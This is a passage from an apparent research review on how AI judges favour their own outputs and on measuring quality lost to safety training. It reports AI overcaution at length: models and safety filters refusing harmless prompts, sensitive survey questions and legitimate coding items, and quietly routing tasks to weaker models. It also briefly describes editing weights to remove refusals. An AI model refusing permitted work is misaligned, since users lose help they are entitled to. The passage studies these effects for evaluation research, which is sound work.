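A judge can have a very high ratio and still be accurate overall. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts on its own code and 1,000 on another model's, and each model fails 100 criteria. The judge wrongly passes 40 of its own failures but only 2 of the other model's, which makes the ratio 20. If it also wrongly fails 18 criteria that the code met, it makes 60 errors in 2,000 verdicts, for an accuracy of 97%. Accuracy is high because most code meets most criteria. The ratio excludes those easy cases, and it becomes very large when the error rate on other models' failures is close to zero. The wrongly passed failures raise the judge's own score by four percentage points and the other model's by only 0.2.

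A much smaller ratio can distort scores more when failures are common. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of other models' failures and 30% of its own, a ratio of only 1.5, and every model fails half the criteria. These errors raise the judge's own score by five points more than the others'. On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference could shift scores by up to 10 points, enough to change the ranking of leading models. The error rates and the effect on the final score should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

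### How much self-preference is real

Much apparent self-preference may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers. Stronger models favoured themselves more, mostly because their answers were more often right. When they were wrong, however, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answer. A stronger judge may therefore wrongly prefer its own answer less often overall, but be harder to correct when it does.

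Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out another possible cause of apparent self-preference. A question that a model answers wrongly is often one that it also finds hard to judge, so it may be guessing when it chooses its own wrong answer. They therefore compare how often the judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses matching wrong answers from another model. If it chooses its own 40% of the time and the other model's 36%, the real self-preference is 4 percentage points.

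When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four well-known studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported values were no longer statistically significant. This seriously challenges the older evidence, although some bias remained.

Guesswork could also explain part of the results for medical answers, but probably not the largest ones. A judge that ranked answers at random would rank its own answer 4.5 on average. This would look like self-preference in a weak model such as Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers the other judges ranked seventh, and like bias against itself in a strong model such as Opus. Random ranking couldn't explain why Sol ranked its own answers 1.7 on average.

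Judges may favour their own text because it looks familiar. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Awuni and colleagues had judges compare texts by other models, including some from the judge's own family. Text from the judge's family was about twice as predictable to the judge, word by word, as other text. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

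In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the familiar wording by having ten models each choose 20 of 200 prewritten story ingredients, such as a character or an event. The models then graded their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7, and seven gave their own higher average scores. The preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. This fits the idea that self-preference depends on wording, though choosing ingredients is very different from writing a report.

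The preference returned when the prompt included labels. A set of ingredients called "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than one attributed to another language model, regardless of who had actually chosen it. The effect was smaller for research proposals, at about 0.2 points out of 10 for overall quality, and it reversed for feasibility, where proposals labelled as the judge's own scored lower.

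In Ansari and colleagues' study, by contrast, adding the models' names to the answers slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A label such as "your own" may have an effect that a model's name does not, because a judge may not connect the name with itself. Hiding authorship makes sense in either case, particularly when a model revises its own drafts and the prompt would otherwise show whose they are. However, it does little to reduce a preference that comes from the text.

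Judging each quality separately may help more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference on pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. It fell by 31.5% on average when judges compared the answers on one quality at a time. The size of the effect is uncertain because some of the pairs probably weren't equal in quality. Pairs counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10, but the two scoring models typically differed by 0.54 points on the same answer.

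### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from several families can reduce self-preference. If one judge in four gives its own family eight extra points, the panel's average rises by only two. Pombal and colleagues found that panels showed less of this bias than single judges on the instruction-following test, but didn't eliminate it.

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by comparing the support a model got from judges of its own family with the support it got from other judges. All four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more obvious method, which compares how one judge treats different families, put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero because the Qwen models wrote the best answers in the study and the Yi models the worst.

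Replacing a balanced panel with a different mix of model families changed 18.5% of the pairwise results. The judges were older models with a strong position bias, so the figure may be lower now. *CoEval* (2026) also reports that the mix of families matters more than the number of judges. For example, if a panel of two Claude models and one Gemini model compared Claude, Gemini and Qwen, two judges would favour Claude and none would favour Qwen.

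*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests leaving out the vote of any judge related to the system under evaluation. In a pairwise comparison, this excludes judges related to either model. But different panels then judge different pairs, and those panels may differ in strictness and quality.

A panel is less useful for correcting ordinary mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families short questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of r, a panel of k judges is worth about

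k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. These questions were much simpler to grade than a report, but the result was similar on pairs of chat answers.

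Using judges from different model families helps against self-preference, because each family favours different texts, but it doesn't help against a bias that all the families share. All five of the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test marked down padded texts, so a majority vote among them would probably do the same.

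## How to test whether safety training lowered quality

Shared biases are a particular problem for a developer who wants to know whether safety training has made a model's answers worse. The training can change how long the answers are, how many warnings they contain and how often the model refuses, and judges may react to all of these. A lower score could therefore reflect the judges' biases rather than a drop in quality.

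### The loss and the matched pair

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the loss as a difference between two scores on the same evaluation:

loss = score without safety training − score with safety training

If a model's reports average 74 out of 100 without safety training and 71 with it, the loss is 3 points. Pairwise comparison instead uses the safety-trained model's win rate against the other model. A win rate of 50% means no loss if ties count as half a win.

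The safety-trained model's score alone can't show whether safety training lowered quality. A low score in Thai, for example, may only mean that the model was never good at Thai (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026, *Who Pays More for Safety?*). Comparing a new release with the previous one doesn't isolate the effect of safety training either, because developers usually change many other things between releases.

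A matched pair of models removes most of these other explanations. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model on the same 60,000 instructions. They then trained one copy on 20,000 safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary instructions, so both had the same amount of training. However, the extra ordinary instructions may have improved the second copy. A third copy that stopped after the first 60,000 would show how much of the difference came from that improvement. Two training runs on identical data can also produce slightly different models, so a small loss in a single pair may be due to chance.

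Outsiders can't build a matched pair for most released models, because the safety data are secret. They can instead edit the released model's weights so that it stops refusing. Researchers find a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then remove it from the weights. This needs no further training, but the edited model only approximates one that never had safety training. If safety training also made the prose vaguer for reasons unrelated to refusing, both versions will be vague and the comparison won't show the change. If the edit damages the model, the comparison will understate the quality lost to safety training.

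### Choosing the prompts

Ordinary tasks rarely involve the behavior that safety training changes. A model that has become too cautious about poisons will still write the same report on the bicycle market. To detect the caution, an evaluator needs harmless prompts that look risky. The test set XSTest has 250 such prompts, including "how do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program.

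| Prompts | What they can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | General side effects, such as forgotten facts or weaker reasoning | Caution that starts only when a request looks risky |
| Harmless prompts that look risky | Over-refusal, and vague or hedged answers | How much quality the average user loses |
| Harmful prompts | Whether the protection works | Quality loss, because a fully helpful answer would be a failure |

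The choice of test prompts can greatly change the measured loss in quality. Suppose 2% of users' requests look risky, and safety training lowers quality scores by 10 points on those and by 1 point on all others. The average loss across all requests is about 1.2 points, most of it from ordinary tasks, but a test that used only risky-looking prompts would show a loss of 10 points. Evaluators should use both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

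Many risky-looking test prompts are short questions, so they reveal little about how well a model writes reports or stories. Better prompts might ask for a chapter of a crime novel in which someone is poisoned, or a history of chemical weapons treaties. Some professional work is also suitable. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tests translation and summarisation for criminal courts, where the material is often disturbing but the task is legitimate. Models refused 6.4% of the translations and 7.2% of the summaries.

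### Separating refusals from worse answers

The court study also shows why evaluators should count refusals separately from implicit quality loss. A single score would mix a very reliable measurement with a poor one. The study's three model judges agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (kappa of about 0.98) and less closely on which contained a disclaimer (0.75 to 0.80). They agreed so little on quality that the researchers dropped that measure.

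A low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are good. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) therefore had GPT-5.1 and human annotators grade answers to 200 prompts separately for refusal, helpfulness and correctness, without knowing which method had produced each answer. A model can also seem cautious when it is only incoherent. *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests models in African languages, has a separate label for answers that fail to help with a harmful request only because they are garbled or off-topic.

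Averaging quality over only the prompts that a model answers can hide a loss. Suppose a model without safety training answers 100 harmless prompts. It averages 85 points on 80 easy ones and 60 on 20 hard ones, for an overall average of 80. After safety training, it refuses ten of the hard prompts, and every remaining answer is 2 points worse. The average over its answers is now 80.2, so quality seems unchanged. On the 90 prompts that both models answered, the average fell by 2 points, from 82.2 to 80.2. If refusals count as zero, the average over all 100 prompts falls from 80 to 72.2.

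Scoring helpfulness only on answers judged safe causes a similar selection problem and can show a loss that didn't happen. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers to risky prompts are safe, and those 60 average 80 points for helpfulness. Safety training leaves them unchanged and turns 35 of the unsafe answers into safe but brief ones that average 40. The average over safe answers drops from 80 to about 65, although none of the original safe answers got worse. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, similarly warns that its refusal rates among safe answers can't be compared with refusal rates over the whole benchmark.

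The remedy is to compare helpfulness on the prompts where both models gave safe answers, and to report how often each model refused or gave an unsafe answer. The helpfulness result still applies only to those shared prompts. An evaluator can also ask for a judgment of the trade-off itself. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers judged safety, helpfulness and the balance between them.

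Judges can also skew the sample by failing to grade some answers. In an early test for *AfriGuard*, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. If a judge declines more often when answers contain dangerous details, it will drop more answers from the model without safety training. Evaluators should therefore report missing verdicts for each model.

### Whether judges go easy on refusals

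Many judge models have also had safety training, so they may treat a refusal as a sign of good behaviour. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, tested this by comparing users' votes with verdicts from GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, from technical ones, such as "I don't have access to real-time data".

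Users preferred an ethical refusal to the other answer 8% of the time, while the model judges GPT-4o and Llama preferred it 31% and 27% of the time. These figures count ties as non-wins, and users chose ties far more often than the judges did. The table uses the published win and loss rates to exclude ties.

| Type of answer | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
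| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The judges were much more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, but not towards refusals in general. The pattern remained after Pasch adjusted for length and for the kind of answer each response was compared with. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

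This leniency could hide much of the damage from over-refusal. Suppose safety training makes a model refuse 10% of harmless prompts and changes nothing else. At the rates in the table, its win rate against the same model without that training would fall from 50% to 46.4% when users judge, but only to 48.8% when GPT-4o does, so GPT-4o would detect a third of the loss. The gap may be smaller for today's judges, since both of these judges are old.

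The judges in Pasch's study may have been right. Some of the prompts asked for harmful things, and users who wanted an answer had reason to vote against a refusal even when refusing was right. User satisfaction is also a poor measure of quality. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

Evidence from users' behaviour is also mixed. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared conversations where a model refused a prompt with ones where it answered a nearly identical prompt, and checked whether the user sent another message. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations with precise enough data, a refusal made another message 3 to 17 percentage points less likely. The other six showed no clear effect. Some users keep writing only to retry the refused request, so another message doesn't always mean they are satisfied.

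The best way to avoid the judges' leniency is to test for over-refusal only on prompts that people have confirmed are harmless. Every full refusal then counts as a failure, so the judge only has to recognise full refusals, which judges do well.

### Checking that the model can still write

Training can also damage a model so badly that a safety score no longer measures safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four small models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one Qwen model's share of answers flagged as harmful rose from 27% to 49%. But models trained this way often answered the harmful questions with a single letter, and the safety judge, Llama Guard, marked many of those letters as unsafe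 even though they reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a model's ability whenever they measure its safety. They also recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is usually high for garbled text. Reporting perplexity is a sensible minimum, but it won't detect implicit quality loss, because a fluent, vague answer can have low perplexity.

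Their results also show why a safety score needs a quality score next to it. SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety during further training, cut a small Llama model's share of harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but the model's accuracy on science questions was 46.3% with the method and 55.4% without it. The choice of safety test also mattered. After mathematics training, a larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise recommend reporting separate scores for ability and safety.

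### How a judge's bias can imitate a loss

Even with a matched pair and suitable prompts, a judge can report a drop in quality that didn't happen. Suppose 60% of texts are good under both models, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones from either model. It passes 30% of the bad texts from the model without safety training, because many are long and look thorough. The safety-trained model's bad texts are shorter, and the judge passes only 20% of them.

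| | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Good texts that pass | 0.9 × 60% = 54% | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Bad texts that pass | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 0.2 × 40% = 8% |
| Total pass rate | 66% | 62% |

The pass rate falls by four points even though quality is unchanged and the judge has become more accurate, wrongly passing fewer bad texts. The same bias can also hide a real loss of quality. If safety training adds long warnings that lead the judge to pass 40% of bad texts, and the share of good texts falls from 60% to 55%, the pass rate rises from 66% to 67.5%.

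Fiedler's comparison of two small models showed that correcting scores with human labels can make a comparison less accurate if the correction uses the same error rates for both models. Here, applying the first model's rates to the second gives (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 53%, so the false loss grows from four points to almost seven.

A larger test doesn't help either. With 5,000 texts from each model, a drop from 66% to 62% would be highly significant, with a p-value of about 0.00003. But that only makes chance an unlikely explanation, and a consistent bias in the judge could still explain the drop. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores for this reason. In simulations using many numerical measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge's agreement with people was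 "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias stands out when a judge has little random error.

### Controls for bias and noise

The most direct check for length bias is to compare answers of similar length. Yoon and colleagues repeated their analysis using only pairs in which the longer answer was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. This kept 66% of the pairs and shrank the differences they were studying by about 30%. But if safety training made answers shorter by removing useful details, matching also hides part of the real loss in quality. An evaluator should therefore report the result with and without matching, and have people read some of the excluded pairs.

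Judging each pair in both orders deals with position bias. The judge should also be the same version throughout, because a stricter version could make quality appear to have dropped when it hasn't. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, in essay scoring, all five version changes it examined altered the judge's strictness, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

Using a judge from another family reduces self-preference. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) did this with judges from Anthropic and Alibaba, neither of which had made the models under test. Self-preference can affect the comparison even in a matched pair, where both models belong to the same family, because a judge that is a released model from that family probably writes more like the safety-trained twin. A judge from another family may still share the general leniency towards refusals, or a reaction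 to length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

Human checks can detect biases that all the judges share if people grade a random sample from each model without knowing which model wrote each text. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to report statistics, but that is a bare minimum. In the example above, 100 labelled texts from one model would include about 40 bad ones, so the estimated share of bad texts that pass would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That is larger than the ten-point change that caused the false loss.

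Finally, the evaluator can compare a model with itself. The model without safety training answers every prompt twice, and the judge compares the two sets as if they came from different models. The true win rate is 50%, so if the result differs from 50% by more than chance would explain, that suggests a fault in the procedure. The comparison also shows how many ties to expect.

Giving the judge two identical texts is a weaker test, because a judge that always declares a tie would pass it. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tried it on 102 texts with two judges and two sets of instructions, and the judges never preferred one copy to the other. But under the stricter instructions, neither judge chose the better of two different answers reliably enough to meet the study's standard. In an earlier experiment, Llama 3.1 8B also called identical texts a tie every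 time. But when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same position before and after the answers were swapped on 58 of them.

### How many comparisons a test needs

A small loss takes a surprisingly large test to detect. Suppose the evaluator excludes ties and tests whether the safety-trained model's win rate differs from 50%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If the true win rate is p, the number of decided pairs needed is approximately

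n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p))²

| True win rate | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 200 |
| 45% | about 800 |
| 47% | about 2,200 |
| 49% | about 20,000 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect the difference. The number of prompts needed is higher still, because some pairs end in ties. If a third do, detecting a win rate of 47% takes about 3,300 prompts. If length matching then removes a third of the remaining pairs, it takes about 5,000. A pair judged in both orders still counts as one pair, and several answers to the same prompt don't count as fully independent pairs.

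Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission matters most when a developer reports no loss of quality. With 200 decided pairs and an observed win rate of 47%, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 54%. The result isn't statistically significant, but it is compatible with both no loss and a loss large enough for users to notice.

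## What has been measured after safety training

Researchers first measured the side effects of safety training with short tests that have right answers, and called the loss the "alignment tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits the first study of it to Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to make InstructGPT. People liked its answers much better, but it got worse at some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French into English. Mixing ordinary text back into the training greatly reduced the loss. That same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models did worse on standard tests than before the training, while the two largest did as well or better.

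Both teams also trained for helpfulness, so their results don't isolate the effect of safety training. The results are still a reason to doubt the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), under which safety training "inevitably" reduces general performance.

*Safety Tax* (2025) measured safety training more directly. The researchers further trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on one of two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal teaches plain refusals, while SafeChain includes the reasoning that leads to a safe answer. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 7.09% with SafeChain and by 30.91% with DirectRefusal, but DirectRefusal reduced harmful answers more. Two other models lost about 15 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after training on DirectRefusal.

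These are large losses, but the tests don't measure the quality of long text. A model could lose 15 points on GPQA and still write good stories, or keep its accuracy and write vaguer reports.

The size of the loss also depends on the safety examples. *Safety Tax* hypothesizes that examples resembling the model's own writing do less damage. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a model writes its own safety examples. With a very small Qwen3 model, this gave better safety than a standard reinforcement learning method, with comparable reasoning. However, such examples may also improve safety less. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, a DeepSeek model trained on SafeChain, which another DeepSeek model had written, gained less safety than other models did.

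*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This drop includes any harm that further training would have caused anyway, so the comparison needs a matched pair of models with equal amounts of training.

### Harmless requests on sensitive subjects

Yoon and colleagues came much closer to measuring implicit quality loss in their August 2026 study because they graded written answers. In their main experiment, they compared four open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) with versions edited so that they no longer refuse. They picked the strongest model in each family because smaller ones follow instructions poorly outside English, and that weakness could be mistaken for harm caused by safety training.

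The models answered three sets of harmless but sensitive prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini then compared the safety-trained model's answers with the edited model's. Agreement between its verdicts and human verdicts had a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66, so the judge could still be consistently biased.

Safety training reduced answer quality more for users of other languages than for English speakers. The gap shrank but did not disappear in the length-matched check, so length explains only part of it. Quality also fell among answers that complied with the request.

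The win rates need careful reading, however. The edited model will win some comparisons even if the two models are equally good, so its win rate shows a net loss only if it exceeds the safety-trained model's. Ties make this more confusing, as two invented languages show:

| | Edited model wins | Safety-trained model wins | Ties | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
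| Language B | 42% | 40% | 18% | 2 points |

The net loss from safety training is five times as large in language A as in language B, although counting only the edited model's wins makes the loss look larger in language B. A judge might call fewer ties in one language because it reads that language better, so a comparison between languages should always include both models' wins.

The finding that other languages lose more than English also doesn't hold for every model. In the Qwen3 family, English lost the most. The main experiment included only four models, so this one exception is enough to make the finding a tendency that depends on how a developer trained the model.

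Damage from the editing could be part of the reason. On general benchmarks, Qwen3 32B scored 69.23 and its edited version scored 65.52, so the comparison probably understates the loss. If the editing did more damage in Thai than in English, the comparison would understate the loss more in Thai, which could make the loss in English appear the largest. Separate benchmark scores for each language would help settle this.

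### One kind of safety training against another

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* tests whether safe-completion training produces more useful answers than training a model to comply or refuse. It gives the example of a request for the electrical details of setting off a firework charge, which might come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. The o3 model, trained to comply or refuse, treated the request as harmless and supplied the numbers. GPT-5, trained with safe-completions, withheld them but offered a list of questions for the manufacturer and a circuit model with the numbers left blank. A real technician would get less from GPT-5 here, so the method doesn't make every answer more helpful.

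During training, the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Invented scores from 0 to 1 show why multiplying matters:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Because the reward is the product of the scores, a flat refusal gets zero, which gives the model an incentive to offer something safe and useful. If the reward were the average, a refusal would still get more than half as much as the best answer.

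GPT-5 and o3 differ in far more than their safety training, so OpenAI also trained a controlled pair, one model with refusals and one with safe-completions. The evaluation used about 9,000 prompts and a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. If the remaining 17% were ties and each counts as half a win, the safe-completion model's win rate was 61.5%. The models' safety scores were close, at 0.90 and 0.87.

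This is good evidence that safe-completions reduce helpfulness less than refusal training does, but it doesn't measure the total reduction, because both models had safety training. For example, if helpfulness on harmless prompts averaged 3.6 without safety training, 3.0 with refusal training, and 3.3 with safe-completions, the comparison would show the 0.3 improvement over refusal training but not the remaining 0.3 loss relative to no safety training.

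The helpfulness scale also somewhat favours the new method, because it gives hard refusals the lowest mark. That makes sense for harmless requests. But when someone asks for help with a crime, a model can score higher by adding alternatives the person didn't want, which doesn't help anyone with a legitimate need. OpenAI breaks down its comparison of GPT-5 and o3 by the user's apparent intent, and only the results for harmless prompts bear on quality loss. Even those averages cover only answers judged safe, so the selection problem applies to them too.

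### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal can start with the training examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to treat harmless features of those requests as triggers for refusal. If many of the examples ask for a story in which a character explains how to commit a crime, the model may become more likely to refuse harmless requests for crime stories. Accounting for these triggers during safety training gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than earlier methods did.

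*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked how likely a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was to refuse three representative prompts as it learned from harmful prompts paired with refusals. One prompt was toxic, one only seemed toxic and one was normal. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing the normal prompt reached about 10%. The model's internal activity was also similar for toxic and seemingly toxic prompts, so learning to refuse one kind raised refusals of the other. Three prompts in one model can't show how common this is, but a developer who stopped training during those phases would release a needlessly cautious model.

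An average refusal rate doesn't show whether refusals are spread evenly across prompts or concentrated on a few. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on harmless prompts written to look like attempts to trick a model, for example with a role-play introduction. The model answered each prompt four times and refused in 17.5% of its answers. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of a refusal, fewer than one in 1,000 would get four refusals in a row (0.175⁴, or 0.0009). In fact 9% of prompts did, and they account for about half of all the refusals. Asking again would help little with those prompts.

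Zahraei, Tur and colleagues followed refusals through the stages of training in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models survey questions about life in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with those of people there. On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as religious tolerance and gender equality, the results for OLMo-32B were:

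| After this stage of training | Refusal rate | Accuracy of the answers given (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy held up. But the accuracy figures exclude refused questions, so the selection problem applies here too. The later training stages also teach much besides safety, so these changes may not be due to safety training alone.

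To see what the models would have answered when they refused, Zahraei and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to every permitted answer at that moment. On the sensitive questions, these hidden answers were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 versus 0.690). They conclude that training mostly suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. The difference in average accuracy was not confirmed on a broader set of 222 questions, so the conclusion is best supported for the few subjects that safety training targets.

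Some of the refusals have little to do with safety. Models with the full training refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions, but they also refused 12.4% of harmless ones, such as how important family is in your life, to which a language model can reasonably reply that it has no family. The difference of 11.5 points is therefore a better estimate of excess caution. It ranged from 37.6 points for an Arabic-specialised model to almost zero for GPT-5, which also gave the most accurate answers to the sensitive questions. So a model can answer such questions well without refusing many of them.

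All these answers are points on a survey scale. A model that declines to answer a survey question about attitudes to divorce may also skip the subject when a user asks for a 3,000-word report on family life in Algeria. An automatic count of refusals would record that report as a success.

### What developers report about released models

Developers' own reports suggest that over-refusal has almost disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The researchers tested each model both through the API without added instructions and with the standing instructions used on claude.ai.

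| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The website's instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.34 percentage points, and safe handling of harmful requests rose by 4.86 points. The tradeoff gets worse as the share of harmless requests grows. If 99% of 100,000 sensitive requests were harmless, the instructions would cause about 340 extra refusals and prevent about 49 harmful answers. That may still be worthwhile if the harm is serious.

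A model passes the over-refusal test if it engages with the request, so the test doesn't measure implicit quality loss. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of the model, without safeguards, which it uses in some tests of dangerous abilities. Comparing reports by that version and the released one on the same topics would be close to a matched-pair comparison, provided the two versions differ in little besides the safeguards.

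Anthropic also ran these tests without classifiers, the separate programs that protect the product and can block a request or an answer. Classifiers can cause far more refusals than the model does. *GlobeBench* (2026) asks models to simulate environments in text, including coding sessions and games. Four Claude models refused a large share of its items. The last column counts refusals as failures and is calculated from the other two.

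| Model | Items refused | Score on the items it answered | Score on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.36% | 44.93% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.97% | 44.22% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.93% | 36.62% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.21% | 36.84% | 7% |

Almost all the refusals (99.4%) came with a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding items but only 11 of 334 games items. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 look equally good on the items they answered, although those items differed between the two models. For someone who needs every item done, Fable 5.1 is about three times as useful.

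The over-refusal rates of 0% in the system card and 41% on *GlobeBench* can both be correct, because the tests use different tasks and only one includes the filters. Readers can therefore learn little about a product from a single over-refusal rate.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts for Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. About three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. Retraining the model would not reduce that part, but the developer can loosen a filter fairly quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms,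 while still barring risky work in virology and toxicology.

Filters can also lower quality without any refusal, because some products pass a flagged request to a weaker model, which gives a complete but worse answer. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), describes this happening to Fable 5 in July. Users complained that the model had become less intelligent, but its weights hadn't changed. A filter was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 can interfere with harmless work, so it lets users choose whether to retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

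Safeguards can affect a model's scores substantially. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, yet according to paddo, their scores in Anthropic's own table are 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Separately trained models could not be matched this closely. However, the comparison shows how much filters lower scores on technical work, and a benchmark full of computer commands probably triggers a cybersecurity filter more often than writing a market report or a short story would. Anthropic estimated in June that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

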